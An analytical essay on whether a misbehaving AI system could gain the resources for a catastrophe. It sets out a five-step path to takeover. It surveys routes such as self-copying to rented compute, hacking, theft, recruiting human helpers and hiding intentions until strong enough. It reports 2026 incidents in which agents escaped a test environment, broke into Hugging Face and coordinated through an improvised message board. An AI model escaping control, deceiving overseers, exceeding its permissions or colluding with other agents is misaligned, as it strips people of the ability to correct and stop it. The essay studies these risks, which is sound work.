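# Could a Misbehaving AI System Gain the Resources for a Catastrophe?

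## The steps between a misbehaving program and a catastrophe

An advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system might do something that its developer or operator did not intend, and in the process gain enough access, money, computing power and physical reach to cause a disaster or, in the extreme case, take power from humans permanently. This risk is usually called loss of control. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the concern in the early decades of computing, and a Californian statute and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers now address it. Specialists disagree sharply about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes some experts who consider human extinction plausible. Others reply that AI systems will never have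 the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

People on both sides of the debate agree that AI systems misbehave. They disagree about what else would have to happen to cause a catastrophe, and an invented example helps show how much that is. In the example, a company asks an AI model to make a slow program pass a speed test and gives it one machine. The model finds a key to the company's account with a cloud provider, which rents out computers by the hour, in a configuration file. It uses the key to start forty more machines without authorisation, and the program passes. On Monday someone in accounts notices the bill and an engineer cancels the key, which shuts down the machines and ends the incident.

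The story would end in catastrophe only if several other things were also true. To keep running after the engineer stepped in, the model would need somewhere else to run and a way to pay for it. Something in its training or instructions would have to make it continue after the program had passed and the task was over. Running on rented computers does not in itself injure anyone, so the model would also need a way to affect the physical world or the people who govern it. Those people would then have to fail to stop it, despite having every reason to try.

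The model in the example is working as an *agent*, which means it acts through tools such as a code editor, a browser or an online account, over many steps and with little human input. Its *weights* are the file of numbers that training produced. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough *compute* (processors, and time on them) can run the model. The forty machines in the example ran the slow program, not the model, whose weights stayed on its developer's servers. The agent therefore gained compute for its task but remained just as dependent on the people who host it.

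*Permissions* are what people have authorised an AI system to do with the resources and opportunities for action that its surroundings offer. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls those resources and opportunities affordances and separates them from permissions. The key in the configuration file was an affordance. Nobody had given the system permission to use it, but no software prevented it from doing so. Much of the practical argument about AI agents concerns this gap between what a system is authorised to do and what it can do.

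### Bugs, shortcuts and behaviour that adapts

"Unexpected behaviour" covers anything an AI system does that its developer or operator did not intend. These behaviours differ greatly in how likely they are to lead to a catastrophe, and a good way to tell them apart is to look at what happens when someone tries to stop them.

Suppose the forty machines had started because a programmer typed 40 instead of 4. That bug may cost a lot of money, and it may recur every night. But once the engineer cancels the key, the script fails, and it keeps failing in the same way until someone repairs it, because it can't look for another way to start the machines.

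Reward hacking is more inventive. In the definition that Bengio and colleagues give, a model finds an unintended shortcut that scores well on a training or evaluation objective without fulfilling the goal behind it. Had the agent rewritten the speed test so that it always reported a pass, that would be a clean instance. No programmer wrote the shortcut, yet it stops at the score: an altered test file brings the agent no machines and no money. (The forty machines themselves are a borderline case. The program really did run faster, and whether that counts as cheating depends on what the company meant by fast.)

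Now suppose the engineer cancels the key and the agent searches for another, opens a new account in the company's name, or moves the job to hours when nobody checks. The agent is now working around the engineer's fix as part of its task, and it will try to work around the next one too. The argument for catastrophe depends on this third kind of behaviour, at least where people have not already given the system dangerous access. The behaviour does not require malice or awareness. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant abilities, including deception, purely by a system's outputs and their effects.

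Misbehaviour can also move from one of these categories to another. Bengio and colleagues note that when developers penalise reward hacking in training, the model can keep using the shortcut while producing outputs that evade the monitor. A fix that works on a bug may therefore select for behaviour that is harder to see when applied to a trained model.

Researchers usually suspect that the adaptive cases stem from *misalignment*, a propensity to act in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. First, developers may specify a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but didn't make its answers correct more often. Second, the model may draw the wrong general lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent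 to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish misalignment from loss of control in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. In their account, a system that robustly pursues its developers' objectives will stay controllable, but people may also keep control of a misaligned system through sufficient safety measures. The agent that walked past the coin, for example, was misaligned but easy to switch off. Misalignment would be much harder to contain if it led to *power-seeking*, which here means gaining or keeping resources and influence beyond what the people in charge of a system have authorised. Uuk and colleagues connect power-seeking to the thesis that resources and continued operation are useful for almost any objective,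 so a sufficiently goal-directed agent will tend to pursue them whatever its objective is.

### What counts as loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Their glossary keeps the 2025 edition's wording, "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues had pointed out that this wording left unclear whether the term covered cases where people can regain control, but only with great difficulty and expense. The 2026 definition includes those cases. It excludes the incident with the forty machines, because cancelling one key fixed everything, and Bengio and colleagues distinguish today's unintended outputs from loss of control scenarios.

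They divide those scenarios into active and passive ones. In active loss of control, the system's behaviour undermines human control, as when an agent disables its monitoring or copies itself out of reach. Passive loss of control can happen without any misbehaviour, as people rely on AI systems for more and more decisions until human oversight is nominal. Uuk and colleagues attribute the passive form to competitive pressure and to trust in the systems' decisions, which gradually become too complex or opaque for anyone to check.

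According to Bengio and colleagues, an active scenario requires three conditions together. First, the system must have sufficient capabilities, including planning and acting over long periods, deceiving and persuading people, evading oversight, and *autonomous replication*, in which a model copies itself to new machines and keeps the copies running without human help. It would have to combine several of these in sequence outside the laboratory, and in February 2026 they judged that current systems fell short. Second, the system must have a propensity to use its capabilities in this harmful way, whether because it is misaligned or because someone instructed it to. Third, people must have deployed it where it has, or can get, the opportunity. That depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, how the agent can interact with the outside world, and what it is permitted to do there. An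 agent with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities to create new computing resources or send model weights elsewhere, while a customer-service chatbot has few such opportunities.

Other definitions set different thresholds, so the same event can count as loss of control under one and as a nuisance under another. The EU's code of practice refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this includes failures that have already happened. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that deleted a database despite an instruction to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They doubt that the drafters meant to include such small failures, because the code also requires a systemic risk to have a significant impact on the European market. Under the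 definition Uuk and colleagues use, control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. Read strictly, that definition might cover the forty machines.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a more basic complaint, that most writers on the subject never explain what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in degrees, and people can lose some of it without any machine gaining any, because AI systems have disrupted something those people depend on, such as the food supply. The company in the example lost a little control over its budget and none over anything else. Chin and colleagues also observe that writers often treat "we lost control of the AI system" as equivalent to "we lost control of our future" without showing how the first would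 lead to the second. This objection is fair, and answering it requires spelling out the steps in between.

### How large a catastrophe

The meaning of "catastrophe" varies at least as much. California's threshold is low for this literature. The state's Senate Bill 53, which applies to the most advanced AI models, has an effective date of 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text of the act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack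 or a serious crime such as murder, extortion or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model evading the control of its developer or user. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier draft that set the figure at more than 100 people, so the number was evidently a drafting choice.

Mass death from an engineered pandemic or a large war would be far above the statutory line, but the survivors might still rebuild. Permanent disempowerment and extinction are more severe. In permanent disempowerment, humans live on but can never recover the power to decide their own future. A *takeover*, in which AI systems gain power over humanity that humans cannot reverse, would be at least disempowerment. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

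Stix and colleagues try to put the whole range on one scale. They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The deleted database belongs here, and so do the forty machines.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though possible. Their illustration is *CyberChain Reaction*, a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, people pull systems offline, and recovery takes a long time.
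- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with extinction as the standard case.

To find the boundaries, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, identified 40 scenarios that fitted some published definition of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. The lower boundary is $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted threshold that the US government has used to mark a national-level event, and the upper boundary is existential catastrophe. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell between the two boundaries, and the other four, all extinctions, reached the upper one. These counts describe what researchers have written about, and Stix and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

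The scale has three weaknesses for this question. First, it is supposed to measure severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) separately from persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but it uses the same estimate of economic damage for both. It therefore has no good place for an agent that quietly copied itself from server to server for a year without breaking anything, which would be highly persistent but hardly severe. The argument about takeover depends on just this sort of event. Second, the study leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain. Third, the middle category is very wide, because the top of the scale is $550 trillion, nearly 400,000 times the lower boundary.

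### The five steps

The route from the cloud bill to a takeover breaks into five steps.

1. The system misbehaves. It pursues its task, or something other than its task, by a route that nobody intended.
2. It gains access that nobody gave it. The key works and the machines start. Many real failures never get this far: the system that deleted the database and the agent that made the purchase misused access they already had.
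3. It keeps that access and enlarges it. For the agent in the example this would mean surviving the cancelled key, with other credentials, money of its own, or a copy of its weights on machines that its developer does not run. Researchers call a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission a *rogue deployment*.
4. It turns what it holds into physical or political power. Compute and money have to become control of equipment, weapons, essential services, or people who will act for it.
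5. It withstands the human response. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. In the example the bill was the sensor, the engineer decided, and cancelling the key was the intervention. A takeover requires that loop to fail everywhere that matters, and to go on failing.

The chance that a given misbehaviour ends in takeover is then the product of four terms, *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅, where each is the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. If each were one half, one misbehaving run in sixteen would end in takeover, and if each were one in a hundred, one in a hundred million would. Small differences of judgement at each step thus compound into very large differences in the final estimate, which partly explains why informed people can draw such different conclusions from the same incidents.

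The formula is easy to misuse, however. Its four terms are not independent, because an agent that can plan and evade oversight well enough to manage step 3 is also more likely to manage steps 4 and 5. Multiplying four small numbers guessed separately will therefore give an answer that is too low. The product also applies to a single run, and companies run agents in very large numbers, so even a tiny probability per run may not be tiny across all runs.

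Some catastrophes don't need all five steps. A cyberattack could reach California's threshold by doing a billion dollars of damage in an afternoon, even if engineers regained full control by the evening. Only permanent outcomes require the system to resist human control indefinitely. The early steps can also be unnecessary if people supply the access themselves. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems already have, or could get for themselves, enough resources and permissions to cause loss of control once something triggers it. They count ordinary malfunctions among the possible triggers, alongside misalignment. In that state, a typing error like entering 40 for 4 might be enough to start a disaster.

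## The case that misbehaviour can grow into a takeover

The agent that started forty machines with a stray key gained nothing it could keep. People who think misbehaviour could lead to a takeover accept that most incidents look like this. Their central claim is that a system doesn't need to start with resources if it can acquire them. An agent on the internet can reach computers with security holes, money that moves electronically, and billions of people, some of whom will do odd jobs for strangers. On this view, the outcome depends on whether the agent gains resources faster than people take them away.

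In a toy model, an agent's resources grow by a fraction *g* each week, while people find and remove a fraction *d*. After *t* weeks the agent holds R₀ × (1 + *g* − *d*)^*t*, where R₀ is what it started with. Its resources grow if *g* is larger than *d* and shrink if *d* is larger, whatever the starting amount. The starting amount affects only how long this takes. An agent needs about twenty doublings to get from one machine to a million, and about ten if it starts with a thousand. In practice, neither rate would stay fixed. The agent would use up the easiest targets first, which lowers *g*, and a larger operation is easier to notice, which raises *d*. The case for takeover therefore depends on the agent having ways of gaining resources that keep working at scale, and some way of staying hidden.

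### Ways to gather resources

An agent could stop depending on its developer by copying itself to other machines. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes how in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026). The agent contacts a company that rents out computing power and finds a way to run on its machines. Nobody can then unplug the agent, he argues, because either it pays its own bill or the customer who pays doesn't know it is there. It could then hack more hardware or look for money, such as Bitcoin.

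Researchers have built a laboratory prototype of the hacking version. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes it in his newsletter *Import AI* as a computer virus that uses AI models to break into machines and then runs those models on the victims' processors. The prototype uses models whose weights are public, so it does not need to steal guarded weights from a leading developer.

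John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, thinks this route isn't feasible for now. He told Gulf News that the smartest current models need massive data centres just to run, and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. This is a strong objection to a leading model spreading across home computers, but a weaker one to an agent hiding inside a large data centre, particularly one that already runs the same model for paying customers.

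Breaking into computers could also bring an AI system money, information and control of equipment. *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists hacking among seven techniques by which an AI system might gain power. Its examples come from human hackers. The Stuxnet virus destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, even though they weren't connected to the internet, and a Russian hack caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2016. One expert told 80,000 Hours that professional security testers frequently get into their clients' systems, including those of banks and national energy grids. These cases show that software can do physical damage and that important systems have security holes, but they are much weaker evidence that one attacker could keep control of thousands of systems at once while their owners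 were trying to repair them.

An AI system could get money by stealing, trading on financial markets, or selling products and services. 80,000 Hours mentions a theft of $624 million from Ronin Network, a cryptocurrency platform, that nobody noticed for six days. For an agent that needs to pay for computers, six days of undetected spending could matter more than the amount stolen. If the agent had bought a second place to run before anyone discovered the first, cancelling one account would no longer end the incident.

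Human helpers would let an agent act in the physical world and give it a legal identity. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropic grant-maker, discusses them at length in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog, Cold Takes. AI systems might win helpers by deceit or blackmail, or by sincerely promising them better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The helpers could then rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that on paper the whole operation would belong to people. An agent could do some of this without a helper, because customers can usually rent server time without appearing in person.

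These routes would reinforce one another. Money pays for computers, computers run more copies of the agent, and more copies can look for security holes, customers and helpers at the same time. So advocates are not reassured by how little the agent took in an early incident. But losses could also compound, because investigators who traced one payment might find the helper, the rented servers and everything else it had bought.

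### Concealment and Bostrom's four phases

An agent that lets people see it gathering resources invites them to stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom built his account of a takeover around this problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his four phases:

1. Pre-criticality. Researchers make a "seed AI", which becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself.
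2. Recursive self-improvement. The seed AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its abilities rise explosively.
3. Covert preparation. It works out a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes from human control if it needs to.
4. Overt implementation. It goes ahead with the plan, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

Bostrom names six abilities, which he calls superpowers, that would most help an AI system take over: improving its own intelligence, strategising, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology, and making money. A system doesn't need all six from the start, because it can use one to develop others. For example, a system that excels at AI research might build itself social skills. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A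 system that met that standard in hacking or strategy would have an obvious path to power, so most of the dispute is about whether any system could meet it.

A story from a later chapter of the book, retold by 80,000 Hours, illustrates the third phase. Self-driving cars crash and autonomous weapons misfire, but such accidents become rarer as the technology improves, and people conclude that smarter systems are safer. A team then builds an AI system that can improve itself, tests it in isolation, finds nothing wrong, and connects it to the internet. The economy grows tremendously and the researchers win acclaim. Then one day everyone dies. The system had understood all along that it needed to look safe until it was strong enough to act. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn.

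If he is right, a good safety record is poor evidence that a very capable system can be trusted, since a trustworthy system and a patient, deceptive one would both produce it. The incident with the forty machines would have come from a system too weak or too short-sighted to wait. The view is also hard to test from outside, because its supporters can read both a run of incidents and a lack of them as warnings. One gap in the argument is that a system would have to learn to hide its aims before it had ever revealed them, while its developers were looking for clumsy early attempts at deception.

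The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, challenges an earlier step in the argument, that greater intelligence brings greater power. Bostrom reasons that a small increase in brain size gave humans a spectacular gain in power, so a machine much more intelligent than humans would gain far more. Davis replies that a much larger increase in brain size, before humans appeared, had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligent machine to stand to people as a person stands to a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might instead be like an elephant to a mouse. His reply doesn't rule out a takeover, but it means that advocates have to show how extra intelligence would become extra power, as the list of routes is meant to do.

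### A scenario in detail

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe one such path in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their fictional scenario, a company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable. The model hides its intentions from its developers and gets a copy of its weights onto machines that Galvanic doesn't control. It acquires money, buys computing power, and works through people, many of whom don't know what they are helping.

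Sable can't kill everyone at this stage because it still needs people to run power stations and factories. So it releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. The survivors, desperate for treatments and short of workers, give it more computing power and let machines replace more of the workforce. Sable no longer needs people once the machines can manage without them.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer this story as one illustration and don't claim to know what path a real system would take. It is useful because it shows how an AI could start with a theft and end up with far greater power. People willingly hand Sable much of what it gains, under pressure from a disaster whose cause they don't understand. Sable also has to succeed at many separate steps. If it had failed at an early one, such as getting its weights out unnoticed, Galvanic could have switched it off.

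Soares sees recent events as an early stage of the same process. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In an interview in The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), first published by the New York Times, he says that such incidents show a willingness to "grab useful resources" when it suits an agent's purposes. The agents took internet access in that case, and he thinks they might next take energy or computing power. In the worst case, they might enlist people who trust them to help them escape or replicate. He says we are not there yet but are on that trajectory.

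Inferring the rest from internet access is a large step. Internet access was useful for the test the agents were taking, while people to help them replicate would be useful mainly to agents that intended to keep running after their task ended. Soares would answer that resources are useful for many different goals, but that claim needs its own evidence.

### Karnofsky's headcount

Karnofsky makes his case without assuming superintelligence. He asks what would happen if an enormous number of AI systems, each only about as capable as a person, coordinated against humanity. He compares them to a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, as numerous as we are and growing fast, that set out to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming even though the attackers had no bodies on Earth.

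His estimate of the numbers relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running one copy for a short time. Whoever trains a human-level system will therefore own enough hardware to run a great many copies of it. He takes his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that forecasts AI progress by comparison with biological brains, and he measures computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. He assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so

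10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3 × 10⁸.

The computing power used to train the system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. According to Karnofsky, that is more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He treats this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money, rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the same hardware, which might quickly increase their number to billions.

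Karnofsky made this estimate in 2022 about a system that he placed, for the sake of the example, around 2036. The result depends on two uncertain numbers, the compute used to train the system and the compute needed to run a copy. His figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and using the central estimate with the same training figure would cut the population to about 30 million. If training took only 10²⁷ FLOP, his own figure for running a copy would give about 300,000 copies, roughly the staff of one very large company. Karnofsky notes that using the report's central assumptions throughout would give a higher figure than his. The calculation also counts each copy as a worker, which is right only if the system can do whatever a person can do remotely with a computer.

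The assumption that the copies would work together looks less speculative than it did in 2022, when Karnofsky suggested in a footnote that AI systems might coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports METR's finding that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, improvised a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of them joined the attack. That is far fewer than 300 million, and the agents were all OpenAI's and taking the same kind of test. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of whether models from rival companies, working on unrelated tasks, would ever take the same side.

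A population of AIs like this would depend on servers that people could find and switch off. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder, but replies that the AIs would need only a modest amount of property safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might set one up through human allies or a deal with a government. They might also stay on a company's servers and fake their output, so that the company believed the servers were earning profits. From a headquarters, the AIs could then build up enough weapons and allies that people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate today to attack many small countries.

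Limiting the number of AI systems would not necessarily help prevent a takeover. Karnofsky borrows the phrase "dry tinder everywhere" from the researcher Carl Shulman to describe a world that restricts human-level AI to a few copies but still has plenty of other computers. An escaped copy would face little competition for those computers. It could multiply while looking like a group of people renting servers to run a trading business.

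Karnofsky also considers the hope that many AI systems, controlled by many different people, would keep each other in check. He argues that this fails if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of each side. That is true given the premise, but he asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people consistently build systems that cooperate to overthrow them, and he leaves the reason for later posts. His argument therefore covers only the last steps to takeover, from a large coordinated population of AIs to physical power and victory. It makes those steps look more feasible than most people would expect, but it doesn't address how likely such a population is to form.

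### Amodei's warning of September 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned of a nearer and more limited danger. In an essay of 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", he argued that the industry should slow down, citing the Hugging Face attack as one reason. Franzen quotes his worry that in six to twelve months a swarm of this kind could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and a persistent one survives attempts to remove it. Amodei says this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the scale would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

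Six to twelve months from that date is March to September 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the warning was right. Amodei says only that a swarm *could be capable* of this, which might be true even if no swarm attempts it.

A longer extract in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* sets out his reasoning. He accepts that the July attack hurt nobody and cost little, but he thinks that a swarm with greater capabilities and "a similar level of misalignment" could have caused catastrophic damage. By this reasoning, if developers make each generation more capable without fixing this fault, the same misconduct will do more harm every time. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

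Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, disputes that the July agents were rogue. He tells Gulf News that they did what they were trained to do, in an environment with extremely lax security. If so, better security might have prevented the attack. But his point does not fully answer Amodei, because agents that hijack computers while doing an assigned task still cause damage.

Thickstun considers an AI takeover of the internet unlikely anytime soon, and other experts call the idea far-fetched because the internet is so divided. Defenders also improve as attackers do. But Gulf News notes that hospitals, schools and water systems can take years to patch their software, and recalls the faulty update from a cybersecurity firm that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world in 2024. That failure reached so many organisations because they all depended on a few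 providers, and an attacker could exploit the same dependence. The prediction that an AI could take over "the entire internet" may be exaggerated, but a takeover of a fraction of it would still be serious.

Outsiders have reason to listen to Amodei because he sees unreleased models, but they should also be careful because he sells the technology he describes as frighteningly powerful. *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) mentions critics who dismissed earlier warnings as hype. Amodei asks for a delay of "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which would be an unusual way to promote a product. But Franzen points out that the only step Anthropic has committed to taking alone, permanent access for outside evaluators, does not slow its own training.

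Even if the warning came true in full, people could recover from the catastrophe. Hundreds of billions of dollars is hundreds of times California's threshold, but well under 1 per cent of the $550 trillion at the top of Stix and colleagues' scale. The swarm would have completed the second and third steps, gaining access and keeping it. To go further, it would have to turn hijacked computers into lasting power over their owners.

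### Small forces and large empires

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru offer some support for the view that a small starting position can be enough. Hernando Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a history textbook excerpt. By 1521 he had taken the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro and a few hundred Spaniards ambushed and captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had some forty thousand men nearby, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. They collected an enormous ransom in gold, then executed him in 1533 and took Cuzco the same year. If modest advantages in weapons and cunning could achieve this, the argument goes, an AI system with far greater advantages might not need many resources at the beginning either.

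However, the Spaniards had a lot of help. Historians cite their firepower, horses and audacity, but also divisions within both empires. Pizarro used internal conflicts to form alliances with local peoples on his way to Cuzco, and Cortés had native allies too. In 1521 smallpox swept through Tenochtitlán, killing thousands and greatly weakening the Aztec army. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* attributes the city's fall as much to the epidemic as to Spanish arms and strategy.

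Cortés's reliance on local allies arguably strengthens the comparison with AI. He lacked the strength to conquer Mexico when he landed, and he gained much of it there by finding people who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. An AI system that recruited human helpers would be doing the same. The allies' fate also fits the comparison, since Cortés later asserted Spanish authority over them.

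Disease is a more serious problem for the analogy, because smallpox was not a product of Spanish intelligence. Defenders reply that even if an epidemic killed nine people in ten, the survivors still vastly outnumbered the invaders, so disease can account for only a factor of ten in the mismatch. But a society that loses nine-tenths of its people may be left with much less than a tenth of its strength. In Peru, smallpox killed the emperor and his heir, two surviving sons fought a civil war, and Pizarro then captured the winner. An AI system could not count on a plague unless it could make one, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

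The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque is a clearer example because he had no epidemic to help him. With about a thousand European soldiers, he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, though he did not topple the great states of Asia. All three men are also famous winners, and a fair estimate of the odds would have to include the small expeditions that failed. The conquerors could also live off the land they invaded, whereas an AI system would at first depend on electricity supplied by the people it was trying to defeat.

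## The case that a software failure stays a software failure

Critics of the takeover argument think AI systems normally depend on people in this way. They accept the first of the five steps, that AI systems misbehave, and most accept the second, that agents sometimes gain access to systems they aren't authorized to use. But they doubt that such failures grow, and they expect the sequence to break at the third, fourth or fifth step. They give several reasons, some stronger than others.

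### Capability without power

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan set out the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They argue that its effects may be enormous but will take decades to arrive, and that people and institutions will shape them. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely.

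Kapoor and Narayanan split the fear of takeover into two causal claims: greater capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of control. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think that nobody can stop very capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather intervene earlier, by stopping capability from turning into power.

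Without the stray key, the same model would have started none of the forty machines. Security engineers have a rule for this called least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task requires. Kapoor and Narayanan list many other methods, including circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, reversible actions, and simpler, more reliable AI systems that monitor more capable ones. They have little faith in requiring a person to approve every action, because the reviewer soon starts approving actions without checking them.

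"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that the way organisations adopt technology filters out dangerous systems. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal them. Its owner would shut it down and redesign it. A system that takes commands so literally would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory, because organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones.

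One of Kapoor and Narayanan's own examples suggests that the filter lets some faulty systems through. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help in predicting it. The case does explain why medicine adopts complex models slowly, which is how Kapoor and Narayanan use it, but the hospitals found the fault only after they had started using the tool.

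A deceptive system would be harder to filter out, since it would behave well until it had the access it wanted. Kapoor and Narayanan call deception an engineering problem, which developers can address by inspecting a model's internals, using other AI systems to look for signs of deception, and relying on further defences outside the model. They describe catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero, but research might tell us. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled whether it would. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mostly from how events will unfold.

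Scott Alexander and colleagues answered Kapoor and Narayanan in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable than the systems those two have in mind. They also doubt that adoption will be cautious, because they think the most aggressive users determine how fast it happens. They cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. When the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update, its owners took it down briefly instead of shutting it down and redesigning it, and millions of people kept using it.

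These examples are weaker than they look, because in most of them the AI only gives advice. Ramarao Kanneganti, a technology executive quoted in The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine*, distinguishes between giving an agent information and giving it authority. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still writes the prescription. However, the AI Futures Project is more concerned with AI developers, governments and armed forces than with hospitals. AI developers face little regulation and use their own newest models immediately. Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission in an argument about whether software can acquire power.

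The two sides differ most over whether external controls can contain a very capable system. Alexander and colleagues borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides adversaries into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password is enough against ordinary criminals, but nothing will stop Mossad. Alexander and colleagues add that intelligence agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their employees are spies. They conclude that controls are valuable while AI is near human level, but that beyond it we would also need systems that don't want to harm us.

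The comparison with Mossad partly assumes its conclusion. Mossad is dangerous partly because it has a state's money, trained people and physical reach, and a newly escaped AI system would have none of these. The comparison with a disloyal employee is better. An AI model that writes a company's code and runs its tests already has access to the company's systems, and the company can't apply least privilege very strictly when the job requires broad access.

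The AI Futures Project has the stronger argument about "speculative" risk. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of one before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. In early March 2020, some people thought a global pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it required unproven assumptions. Not knowing whether a risk is zero doesn't justify acting as if it were. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend making society more resilient to catastrophes of every kind, so they don't quite argue for acting as if the risk were zero.

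### What the 2026 incidents changed

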